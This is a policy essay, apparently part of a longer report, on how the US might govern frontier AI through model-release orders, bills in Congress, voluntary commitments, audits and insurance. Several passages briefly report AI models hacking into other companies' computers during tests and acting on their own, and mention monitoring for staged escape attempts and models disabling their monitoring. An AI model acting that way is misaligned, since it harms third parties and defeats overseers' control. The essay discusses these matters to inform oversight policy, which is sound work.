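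The order did not fit the danger well, though, and stopped it only because Anthropic went further than the order required. If criminals could use Fable 5 to break into hospitals, barring foreigners would still have let American criminals use it. A foreign intelligence service could presumably have used an American's account. The order would also have taken the models away from defenders in allied countries.

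Governments also have to decide how serious a bypass must be to justify withdrawing a model. If the British institute can get past every model's safeguards, the existence of a bypass can't be enough, or no company could release anything. A sensible standard would depend on how much skill the bypass takes, what the model then does, and whether models already available do the same. Officials may have considered all of this. Four days after the directive, the Chinese company Z.AI published GLM-5.2 for anyone to download, and no American official could prevent that. GLM-5.2 was months behind the best American models at hacking, so the action against Anthropic could still be useful, but the release limited how long.

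So the security case supports a quick, temporary stop, but it does much less to justify the secrecy afterwards. The NSA has good reason to hide its test questions, since developers could otherwise train their models to pass or fail the test. But publishing the time limits, the grounds for a refusal and the name of the official who decides would not help an attacker.

### Less law, but not less power

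The Trump administration came into office intending to leave AI companies alone, and it cancelled President Biden's order on AI, whose main requirement for developers was to send reports to the government. Eighteen months later, the administration was deciding when new models could launch. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes this as case-by-case intervention without clear rules.

This should trouble anyone who wants a small state. Even without an AI statute, the government had power over AI through export controls, purchasing and many other laws. But no law specified when it could act, for how long, or who could overrule it. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), Hayek argued that government should be "bound by rules fixed and announced beforehand" so that people could plan around them. By that standard, a published law that bans something specific can restrict a company less than an official's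 unexplained request.

The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, argues that when government approval is all a company still needs to earn revenue from a model, officials can ask for concessions, including over what the model says. It cites China, where the government decides which AI products people may use, as an example of where this leads.

Going to court offers only limited protection here. The main export control statute, passed in 2018, exempts most decisions under it from the ordinary law on challenging federal agencies. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government never published the directive, so outsiders have only Anthropic's description of its legal basis. A company can still bring a constitutional claim. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein did so in the 1990s, when the government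 required an export licence to publish encryption software. An appeals panel ruled for him in 1999, partly because officials had almost unlimited discretion and the scheme lacked proper time limits and court review. But the court withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, the government relaxed its rules, and the question was never fully settled. Bernstein wanted to publish source code, and a judge might not see selling access to a model as the same kind of speech.

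Supporters of minimal intervention can respond in two ways. They can try to remove the old powers, for instance by amending export law so that officials can't use it to control releases at home, or they can accept a narrow new power that replaces the old ones. Removing the old powers is closer to their principles, but it would leave the government with no power to use in a real emergency, and a frightened president would probably find another statute. Replacing them is also risky, because officials may use a lawful and convenient power more often than an awkward one. On balance, replacement looks better, provided that the new law actually prevents officials from using the old powers.

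### What the companies have asked for

Anthropic took the second view even in the week the government forced its best models offline. It said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", as quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026). The June directive met none of these criteria.

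OpenAI has changed its position more than once. In 2023 it wanted governments to license powerful models. In May 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". A year later the company temporarily accepted something very close to that requirement for GPT-5.6. In December 2026 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for standards to keep people in control of AI.

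In March 2025, Google asked the White House for a single national approach that would override state laws on frontier models, and warned against overly broad disclosure requirements. Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, publishes a safety framework under which the company itself decides whether a model is safe enough to release.

A middle course between requiring government approval and relying on companies' goodwill is to make testing compulsory without letting the tester block a release. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) reviews a blueprint that would do this and give CAISI a deadline. The institute observes that this check is only as strong as CAISI's ability to keep up with every release. If CAISI is too busy to test a model before the deadline, the model can be released anyway.

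American drug law once had a similar deadline. Under a 1938 act, a company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. In 1960 FDA examiner Frances Kelsey doubted the evidence for a sedative called thalidomide, and kept the application from taking effect by repeatedly declaring it incomplete. The drug was later found to have caused severe birth defects in other countries. In 1962 Congress required FDA approval before a new drug could be sold. The old deadline worked in this case because Kelsey was persistent and had the power to object, which CAISI would not have under the blueprint.

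### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals on frontier AI that Congress had by early December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, a sharp change after a year of White House pressure to override them.

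| | What sets it off | Who can stop a release | Time limits and appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of June 2 | A high score on a secret hacking test | Officially nobody | Up to 30 days of access; no published appeal |
| Directive of June 12 | A reported way past safeguards | Commerce Department | None published |
| Anthropic's proposal | An unsafe release | Government, under a statute | A fair and transparent process |
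| FRONTIER Act (July version) | Imminent catastrophic risk | Commerce secretary | 45 or 90 days; hearing, then federal court |
| MONITOR Act | Any release of an advanced model | New regulator in Commerce | No release until approval |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Unacceptable danger under federal standards | Commerce secretary | Sponsors promise due process |

The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, is the lightest of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards. Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) describes the bill as it stood in July, before Trahan revised it. The bill's emergency power is the most interesting part for anyone worried about June. The commerce secretary could suspend a model on a preliminary finding that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk, which the bill defines much as the state laws do. That order would expire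 after 45 days. A final order would require a full written finding and expire after 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only on fresh evidence. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and then go to federal court in Washington. Congress would receive a copy of every order.

Disobeying an order would cost a developer up to $10 million per violation per day, or $450 million over a 45-day order. That is a large sum even for a frontier developer, unlike the $1 million penalties in the state laws.

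The July bill would also have made this the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Supporters of a small state should care about this provision more than any other in the bill. But an official could avoid it by saying that an export order concerned a foreign rival's access, not catastrophic risk, and the government could defend the June directive that way. A tighter version would cover any order whose main effect is to take a model off the American market.

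Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on December 3, goes much further and would require approval before a developer can release an advanced model. Independent organisations would check the models. Schiff argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that Congress had failed to regulate social media and that AI companies' voluntary internal monitoring should become mandatory for all of them. Hashim and colleagues note that the act would in effect make the Trump administration's current practice official. The important difference is that the rules would be public.

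The SAFE AI Act is the only one with a Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah, who joined the Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer. Jacobs says in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) that emergency powers would be for a "serious and immediate danger". Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models both before the companies use them internally and before release. This addresses a gap in any scheme that starts at release. The models that broke into other companies' computers in the summer of 2026 did so during tests, and a rule about public release would not have stopped them.

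The draft would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. It would let CAISI limit how fast a model's abilities grow, which Hashim and colleagues think amounts to a power to ban fully automated AI research. They consider the draft the strongest bill and welcome its strength. A sceptic can agree that it is strong and be alarmed, because a power over the pace of research gives the government much more control over a company than a power to delay one product.

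### The cost of waiting

The best downloadable Chinese models have recently been about four months behind the leading models at hacking, so a 30-day review uses up about a quarter of an American developer's lead over them, and a 90-day order uses up about three-quarters. Delays also hurt customers, including those who would have used the model to repair their software.

The best evidence on what is lost by requiring permission comes from drug regulation. Sam Peltzman found in 1973 that the number of new drugs reaching American patients each year had fallen by more than half after the 1962 law. Later comparisons showed that a good part of the fall also happened in Britain, which had looser rules, so Peltzman's figure overstates the law's effect, though some of the loss was real. The Food and Drug Administration also became faster once it had more money. In 1992 Congress let it charge companies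 fees and hire more reviewers in return for meeting deadlines, and by the end of the decade typical approval times had fallen from about two years to about one.

Testing a model needn't take nearly that long, because testers don't have to wait for patients to recover. Because there are only about five frontier developers, a well-staffed office could probably keep a 30-day promise. CAISI isn't yet staffed well enough to do so. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) calls it tiny and notes that it had no permanent leader in November.

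It also matters whether officials review every model or only stop the alarming ones. Suppose developers release 20 frontier models a year and one is dangerous. Reviewing each model for 30 days causes 600 days of delay in total. Using an emergency power to stop three suspicious models for 45 days each causes 135 days in total, but the dangerous model may have been public for a week before anybody acts.

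How much that week matters depends on how the company releases the model. Anthropic could switch Fable 5 off for everyone in an evening because it ran on computers the company controlled. Nobody can recall a model once its weights are on the internet. The case for requiring approval before release is therefore much stronger for downloadable models than for hosted ones, at least above some level of dangerous ability. But American developers of open models would then have to wait while Chinese developers didn't. For hosted models, an emergency power with a short time limit seems better, though it would come too late for a model that could do irreversible damage within days.

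The EU has taken roughly this approach. Its AI Act doesn't require approval before a frontier model goes on sale, but it lets the European Commission tell a developer to restrict or recall a model and fine it for refusing. Developers can challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU's courts.

### Who would control the regulator?

Stigler's theory predicts that AI companies would end up running any agency that licenses them. Schiff is glad that the biggest companies are "clamoring for regulation", but Stigler would have asked what they expected to gain. Evaluators who work inside a company for years may also come to share its views. To prevent this, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which keeps inspectors at every American nuclear power station, moves them on after at most seven years. With so few AI developers, rotating evaluators among them would be easy, but many evaluators would still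 hope to work for one of the companies later.

Recent events point to the opposite danger at least as strongly. The White House has been gaining control of CAISI. Around April, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage it, and by October the administration was planning to move three of its senior staff to the White House (Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026)). In November, sources told the Associated Press that CAISI staff had been instructed to report informally to a White House office (PBS News' *AP sources* (2026)). CAISI had also stopped publishing its research. These changes may have an innocent explanation, such as a wish for better coordination, but a tester that answers to the president's staff and no longer publishes its research is a poor judge of whether the president has treated a company fairly.

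All three bills would put the new power in the Commerce Department, which issued the June directive. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have let the commerce secretary choose the regulator. Its sponsors could set up an independent commission instead, but the Supreme Court has recently let the president dismiss members of several such bodies. Published reasons, expiry dates and judicial review would probably protect companies better than any choice about which body holds the power. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that favours AI regulation, also calls for a fair and clearly defined procedure for pausing a release. On this point, the group's position is close to that of people who would prefer no regulator at all.

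Companies also fear that inspectors will leak their secrets. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that NetChoice, which represents technology firms, objected to an earlier and much longer draft of the FRONTIER Act because its audits could expose trade secrets and private records. The objection is fair, particularly when evaluators move between competitors. But banks and drug makers have undergone similar inspections for decades, with criminal penalties for officials who disclose confidential information.

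### Small developers

A startup can't spare a lawyer for a federal review. The July version of the FRONTIER Act addressed this by applying its heaviest duties only to developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years. Every company that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations still had some reporting duties and was subject to the emergency power.

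A developer's size is a fair guide to whether it can afford the paperwork, but not to whether it might build something dangerous, and it will become a worse guide to danger as training gets cheaper. The June order instead uses a model's ability, which makes more sense for a safety rule, but both the test and the threshold are secret. OpenAI has staff who talk to the NSA every week, or could easily hire some. A company of thirty people may not discover that its model is covered until it has promised customers a launch date. Officials could easily fix this by publishing a rough unclassified version of the test, so that most small developers could tell that the order doesn't cover their models.

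Limited releases also hurt small companies that build products on other companies' models. If a large bank is a trusted partner and a financial startup isn't, the bank gets the new model first. A twelve-day wait, as with GPT-5.6, is a nuisance for the startup, but a wait of several months would give the bank a serious advantage. Companies left out would have no one to complain to, since the government doesn't publish how it chooses trusted partners.

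None of the bills will change this soon. The SAFE AI Act would give the commerce secretary emergency powers almost at once, but most of its other measures would start 18 months after it became law. If Congress passed it in March 2027, which would be very quick, those measures would begin in September 2028. By then developers may have released several more generations of models under a framework that the public has never seen.

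## Can self-regulation, private audits and insurance do a regulator's work?

Since the bills in Congress are unlikely to have much effect before 2028, the White House is relying on promises from the companies. In the summer of 2026, several companies' models broke into other people's computers. On September 29, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although both had made similar promises in 2023.

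Private oversight can go well beyond promises. Companies can hire outside auditors, governments can license private regulators, and insurers can refuse to cover careless firms. Other industries have tried most of these methods for decades, so there is better evidence on how they work than there is for most ideas about governing AI.

### The Joint Commitment

Each company will set up four layers of control, according to the accord's text as printed in Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). The accord gave no dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that on December 3 the companies agreed with a White House task force on the dates below.

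| Layer | What it does | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what models can do and how they behave, in training and in use, and keep them from hacking | Timetable by December 31, 2026; minimum standards by January 31, 2027 |
| Internal team | Checks that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems | Formed by December 31, 2026 |
| External auditor | Assesses independently whether the controls work | Hired by December 31, 2026; no date for finishing |
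| Committee of the board | Receives the reports and sees that problems get fixed | Aims to meet by January 31, 2027 |

Companies face no penalty for missing a date or breaking the accord. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that nobody announced a way to enforce it. The dates are also in an odd order, since companies will hire auditors up to a month before minimum standards exist, and the board committees aim to review compliance by the day those standards are due.

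The third layer has a more serious weakness. The auditor will assess whether the controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what the controls are intended to do. If a company plans to monitor 1% of its model's actions and does so, the control passes, even if that is far too few. The company also chooses and pays the auditor, and the accord doesn't require anyone to publish the results.

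The promise may still have some legal force. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, and investors can sue over false statements. Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public, so falsely announcing that its controls had passed an audit could cost it a great deal. But a company that announces nothing hasn't deceived anyone. Duball also notes that Trump left the FTC out when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI.

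Supporters can fairly point out that if the companies keep to the dates, they will have outside auditors about three months after signing. Illinois is the only state with a law requiring independent audits of frontier developers, and that requirement doesn't start until 2028.

### A welcome from Cato and objections from Brookings

*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls the accord in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, but adds that other questions about governing frontier AI remain unanswered. The accord would appeal to someone who wants a small state because it creates no agency, keeps no newcomers out of the market, and leaves each company to work out its own controls.

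Tom Wheeler of the Brookings Institution, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission under President Obama, objects to that last freedom in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026), arguing that companies can define the scope and scale of their own oversight. He had already argued, in *The empty national AI policy framework*, that the main question is whether the rules come from those who hold power over AI or from democratic institutions. The essay discloses that Google, Meta and Amazon give money to Brookings, though Wheeler's argument does not favor them. Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) takes a middle position, arguing that such promises can work if backed by binding enforcement or federal oversight. Beier and MacCarthy (2026), also writing for Brookings, want something between industry self-regulation and strict approval before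 release in *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*.

The people who signed the accord don't agree on what it is either. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as the companies accepting responsibility. Much of the disagreement between Cato and Brookings arises for the same reason, because a promise with no penalty can be a good first step even if it would work poorly as a permanent system.

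According to Basu, the *New York Times* reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is right, an internal team like the one in the second layer might have changed little, since staff had already given the warning. The warning would have needed to reach somebody who could overrule the executives. The board committee is supposed to fill that role, and how well it works will depend on who sits on it.

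### How companies kept the promises of 2023

The accord's predecessor has a longer track record. In July 2023, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House (Ee and O'Brien, *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*). Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined the following year. The companies intended the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) to last until regulation covered the same issues. They promised, among other things, to test models before release, share information about dangers, protect model weights, reward outsiders who report flaws, and publish what each important new model could and couldn't do.

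In 2025 a group of researchers scored all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, but the average was a little over half. Scores were lowest for protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

Those zeros may reflect a lack of disclosure rather than bad security, because the researchers could count only public evidence and a company has good reason not to describe its security in detail. But outsiders can't tell which, and that is a problem for any promise that only the company can check. Scores also differed between companies, and since OpenAI could score 83%, most of the promises can't have been impossibly vague or expensive.

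The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI, graded seven leading companies on their overall safety practices in July 2025. The best grade was Anthropic's C+. These grades are weaker evidence than the counts of disclosures because they come from an advocacy group and rest on reviewers' judgement, but both suggest that performance is uneven.

Americans for Responsible Innovation accuses developers of backsliding on their commitments. Google publicly released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its safety information about three weeks later. In mid-April, OpenAI revised its safety framework to say it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Neither company abandoned its promises. Google called its model experimental, and OpenAI said it would still keep its safeguards at a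 protective level. But both actions are what the theory of racing predicts, because promises are hardest to keep when a rival is about to get ahead.

### Making companies buy a regulator

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed a way to keep private expertise while making oversight compulsory. They call it a regulatory market, and set it out most fully in *Regulatory Markets: The Future of AI Governance* (2023). It works in five steps:

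1. The government decides what outcomes it wants, such as a maximum rate of accidents, but not how to achieve them.
2. Private organisations apply for a licence to regulate. Each has to show that its methods would achieve the outcomes.
3. The law requires every AI company in the market to buy oversight from a licensed regulator, though the company can choose which one.
4. The private regulator writes detailed rules for its customers and checks that they follow them.
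5. The government checks the private regulators' results, and suspends or withdraws the licence of any that fail.

Private regulators answer two complaints about ordinary regulation. They can pay the salaries that engineers expect, which government offices can't, and several competing regulators can try different methods. If one is slow or asks for pointless paperwork, the companies it regulates can switch to another.

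Customers can also leave a regulator for being too strict. Only the fifth step keeps regulators from competing to be the most lenient, and it depends on the government being able to see bad results. The government can do this for frequent harms, such as crashes by self-driving cars, but it is much harder for rare catastrophes. Suppose the government allows each AI developer a 0.1% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, and a lax regulator with two customers lets each one's chance rise to 1%. There would still be about an 82% chance that neither customer causes a catastrophe in ten years. The government would have to judge regulators by something it can observe more often, such as how quickly their customers notice a staged escape attempt.

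A California bill, S.B. 813, proposed a voluntary version in 2025. The attorney general would have approved independent bodies to verify AI models, and developers that earned their certificate would have gained some protection in lawsuits over injury or property damage. The bill stalled in committee. Rewarding certification is a sensible way to attract companies without forcing them, but a lenient verifier that passed a dangerous model would also weaken its victims' case in court. Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act also uses independent organisations to check models, but adds a federal regulator's approval.

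### One private regulator or several?

AI companies mostly prefer a single industry body. In June 2026, Google proposed an independent organisation, backed by industry and overseen by the federal government, that would set safety standards and verify voluntary audits (Walker, 2026, *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*). Three weeks later Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called for a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), according to *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026). FINRA is a private body, supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), that writes rules for American stockbrokers, inspects them and can expel them. Lawfare published a similar proposal, which notes that every major frontier developer except xAI already belongs to a common industry group.

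*Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI* (Frazier 2026, Cato) explains why the FINRA model may not stay private for long. Congress at first let the stock exchanges largely govern themselves. The SEC's chairman in the 1930s compared the government's role to keeping a loaded shotgun behind the door. After repeated failures of self-regulation, Congress gave the SEC far more control in 1975, and the SEC now approves many of the private bodies' rules and reviews their decisions. Courts have also moved toward more government oversight. In 2024 a federal appeals court concluded that FINRA probably couldn't expel a firm through a fast procedure before the SEC had reviewed the case, because expulsion would in effect put the firm out of business.

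An AI body that could block a model would have at least as much power over its members. Frazier argues that the Constitution would then require close government supervision, which would bring back the delays that self-regulation was meant to avoid. He would split the work between several private evaluators. One for hacking might answer to the cybersecurity agency CISA and one for biological danger to the Department of Health and Human Services, while the federal testing office would set a minimum standard for all of them. The private bodies would write standards, test and audit, but a federal agency would have to impose any penalty or stop any release itself, or promptly review the decision before it took effect.

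Separating testing from coercion seems right, and the idea is notable coming from a libertarian think tank. Dividing evaluators by subject is less convincing for frontier models. The same model writes software, answers questions about viruses and runs for hours as an agent, so its developer would need to satisfy every evaluator, and no evaluator might be responsible for a danger that falls between two subjects. Frazier also accepts that companies would try to pick the most lenient evaluator.

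CEPA's *A High-Voltage Vision to Regulate AI* prefers the electricity grid as a model. American utilities formed a reliability council after a blackout in 1965 and wrote voluntary standards for the grid. In August 2003, a failure that began in Ohio cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, and investigators found that companies had broken several of those standards. Congress responded by making the standards mandatory in 2005. The industry still drafts them, but a federal commission approves them, and companies that break them face fines.

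### What an AI audit would involve

Auditing has a narrower aim than regulation, since an auditor reports what it finds and leaves the decision to others. The most detailed plan for AI is *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by Miles Brundage, formerly a policy researcher at OpenAI, and many co-authors. They define an audit as outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and an assessment of its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on secure access to non-public information.

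How much an outsider can check depends on access. Someone with only a public chatbot can find out whether it refuses to explain how to make a poison. But they would have to see the developer's monitoring, read the records and talk to the staff to find out whether the developer would notice if the model tried to disable that monitoring.

Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. The lowest is a time-limited check of particular systems, and the highest is continuous verification that should work even if a company tries to deceive the auditor. They recommend the lowest level as a baseline for frontier developers now, and the next level as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The scale is useful because "audit" can otherwise mean anything from a week of interviews to years of inspection. The Joint Commitment doesn't specify a level, so six companies could each mean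 something different by an audit.

The plan leaves most of the inspecting to private auditors, with the government as a backstop, because the two have different strengths. Private auditors can hire specialists and work at the companies' pace, but if a company refuses to hand over a record, they can only complain or resign. A public authority can demand the record, punish a company for falsifying it, and bar an auditor that sells favorable reports. Without such an authority, auditors depend on the goodwill of the companies they audit, and there is unusually good evidence on how that dependence affects audits.

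### Who pays the auditor?

The Indian state of Gujarat has long required factories that could pollute heavily to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor. Each factory used to choose and pay its own auditor, as AI companies will under the Joint Commitment. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment there with the state's pollution regulator and published the results in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*.

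The experimenters randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to a new system, while the rest kept the old one. Under the new system, the experimenters chose each factory's auditor at random. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover proper measurements and a modest profit. Independent engineers repeated the auditor's measurements at a random sample of factories. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their reports matched those repeat measurements.

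Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories broke the limit for particles in smoke, while repeat measurements showed that 59% did. The false readings tended to fall just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report that a factory complied when it didn't. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly about the factories in the new one. Their skills and equipment were the same for both, so the difference must come from the system.

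The factories then cut their emissions by an average of about 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between factories, with most of the reduction at those that had polluted the most. The regulator had started getting accurate reports, and owners knew that it was harshest with extreme polluters. It hadn't become stricter or raised any penalty. In 2015 Gujarat made random assignment part of its official system.

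The experiment introduced all its changes together in the first year, so it can't show how much each one contributed. The repeat measurements or the higher fees alone might have been enough. It also concerned a quantity that an engineer can measure with a probe in a chimney. Two competent auditors might honestly disagree about whether a model's safeguards are adequate, so a second opinion would be a poor test of honesty there. But parts of an AI audit are closer to a physical measurement, such as checking whether the company monitored a training run or whether its alarm went off during a staged escape.

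### Mortgage ratings before 2008

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay. Investors bought the ratings until around 1970, but since then borrowers have mostly paid for them. Many American financial rules also relied on ratings from agencies that the SEC recognised, so borrowers needed a rating whether or not investors trusted it.

The arrangement failed badly with mortgage securities, which bundled thousands of home loans. A bank could show a bundle to several rating agencies and hire the one that offered the highest rating. In 2011, the commission that Congress set up to investigate the financial crisis reported that Moody's, one of the agencies, had downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities that it had given its top rating in 2006.

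Borrowers also paid for ratings of ordinary company bonds, and those ratings held up much better. One likely reason is that thousands of companies issue bonds, so losing any one of them would do an agency little harm, whereas a few large banks arranged most of the mortgage securities and could each take a lot of business elsewhere. Agencies also had a long record of bond defaults to learn from, but little history for the new mortgage securities. AI auditing has both disadvantages, with about six large customers and hardly any history.

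The Senate voted in 2010 to have a public board assign credit rating agencies to some securities, much as the experiment in Gujarat assigned auditors. The final law required the SEC to study the idea, but the SEC never adopted it.

### Boeing's own inspectors

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has delegated parts of its work to private engineers for most of its history and couldn't certify a modern airliner without them. Flying became very safe over that period. For decades the FAA appointed these engineers itself, and they reported to its specialists. From 2009, Boeing selected the engineers who did this work at the company, and they reported to Boeing managers.

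While rushing to develop the 737 MAX to match a new Airbus, Boeing added software that could push the plane's nose down based on readings from a single sensor. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. A House committee found that Boeing had withheld important information about the software from the FAA, and that letting Boeing engineers act on the FAA's behalf had weakened oversight. In a 2016 survey of these engineers, 39% of respondents said they had seen undue pressure. The FAA had only a few dozen people to supervise about 1,500 of these engineers.

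In 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve each of these engineers and forbade companies to interfere with them, but it kept the system of delegation. An AI company's internal safety team under the Joint Commitment is in a weaker position than Boeing's engineers were, since it doesn't act for any public agency and no law shields it from pressure from managers.

### The nuclear operators' institute

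The best case for self-regulation comes from nuclear power. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Within nine months, American utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. Its teams, which include engineers on loan from other utilities, visit each plant about every two years and grade it from 1 to 5.

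INPO keeps the grades from the public, but utility heads have seen how their plants compare with others. The political scientist Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), describes how much they disliked being near the bottom. Grades also affect what a utility pays the industry's own insurance company. Since an accident anywhere could close every plant in the country, each utility had a strong reason to worry about the worst performer.

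American reactors became far more reliable, going from less than 60% of their possible output around 1980 to about 90% since the early 2000s. INPO was only partly responsible, because the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission also became stricter after 1979 and better operators bought many of the weaker plants.

INPO relied on that regulator. It criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much result. In 1987 the commission closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the utility's board that its managers were to blame, and the top executives soon left. INPO and the commission both missed the damage at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten a football-sized hole into the reactor's lid.

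AI companies depend on each other's safety to some extent, because a disaster at one would lead to new rules for all of them. Nuclear utilities in the 1980s shared the same risk, but most had a local monopoly, so they lost nothing by teaching a neighbour how to run a reactor. AI companies compete with each other, and an engineer on loan from OpenAI who spent two weeks inspecting Anthropic would learn things worth billions of dollars.

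### What insurers can price

Insurers have sometimes acted as regulators without being officially appointed. The Hartford Steam Boiler company, founded in 1866 when boilers often exploded, sent engineers to inspect the boilers it insured. An owner who ignored their advice could lose the insurance. The inspectors worked for the company that would have to pay if a boiler exploded, so they had reason to be strict.

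Insurance works when losses are frequent enough to measure and don't all happen together. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses that use AI, and each has a 1% yearly chance of a $1 million loss. If the losses are independent, the insurer expects about 100 claims a year and will very rarely have more than 130, so it can set a price with confidence. Now suppose all 10,000 use the same model, which has a 1% yearly chance of a flaw that causes a $1 million loss at every business. The average yearly loss is still $100 million, but in most years nobody claims, and if the flaw appears the insurer owes $10 billion.

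The insurance market for smaller AI risks is growing. Specialist insurers sell cover for chatbots that mislead customers and models that perform worse than their sellers guaranteed. A startup called the AI Underwriting Company combines a safety standard, an audit and insurance for AI agents. Other insurers are moving to exclude AI risks. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general business policies. Ordinary policies already exclude war and nuclear accidents, and since 2023 Lloyd's of London has required cyber policies to exclude the most damaging attacks by states.

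Frontier developers are the hardest companies to insure. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources put the figure much lower. An insurer that owes at most $300 million has no financial reason to care whether a disaster costs $300 million or $1 trillion, so the judgment-proof problem recurs at a smaller scale. Even the world's reinsurers, which insure other insurers, together held less than $1 trillion of capital in 2025.

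Nobody yet knows who would be liable, either. Duball reports that Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". OpenAI faces a class action under California's computer crime law over the attack on Hugging Face. The plaintiffs argue that it is no defence to say the model acted on its own. Insurers can't price a risk until they know who has to pay, so a few decided cases would help them more than any new standard.

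### How nuclear operators share the bill

In the 1950s, private insurers wouldn't fully cover nuclear reactors, and companies wouldn't build them without cover, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. The act now requires each plant site to carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owner of every large reactor owes up to about $166 million per reactor, payable in yearly instalments. With around 95 reactors, the insurance and these payments come to roughly $16 billion. Above that total the owners owe nothing, and Congress has promised only to consider what else to do for the victims.

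Utilities pay nothing into the shared layer in advance, so it costs them little in a year without an accident. But each could owe up to $166 million per reactor after an accident at another utility's plant, which gives it a reason to care how the others behave. That liability helps explain INPO's inspections. The industry has never needed the shared layer, even after Three Mile Island, which cost the private insurers about $71 million.

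The liability cap is harder to defend. Japan's government has put the cost of compensation and clean-up after the 2011 Fukushima accident at well over $100 billion, several times the American limit. The cap subsidises nuclear power by sparing the industry any costs above the limit, and it weakens the incentive to prevent the worst accidents. People who want the state to stay out of markets have criticised it for these reasons.

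A similar pool for AI would have far fewer members. If six developers each owed up to $10 billion after a catastrophe, the pool would hold $60 billion, or 6% of a $1 trillion loss, and their share prices would probably collapse at the same time. The pool would be more useful for preventing a disaster than for paying for one, because a company that could owe $10 billion for a rival's carelessness would want to see the rival's audit. The law would have to require developers to join, since none will volunteer to insure its competitors.

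### When private oversight has worked

Private overseers did well where the firms they checked couldn't reward them for being lenient. In Gujarat, the auditor got the same fee whatever it found. INPO fits this pattern less obviously because the utilities pay for it, but they pay jointly and no single utility can replace it. By contrast, a bank could replace its rating agency, and Boeing's managers could decide the careers of the engineers who checked their work.

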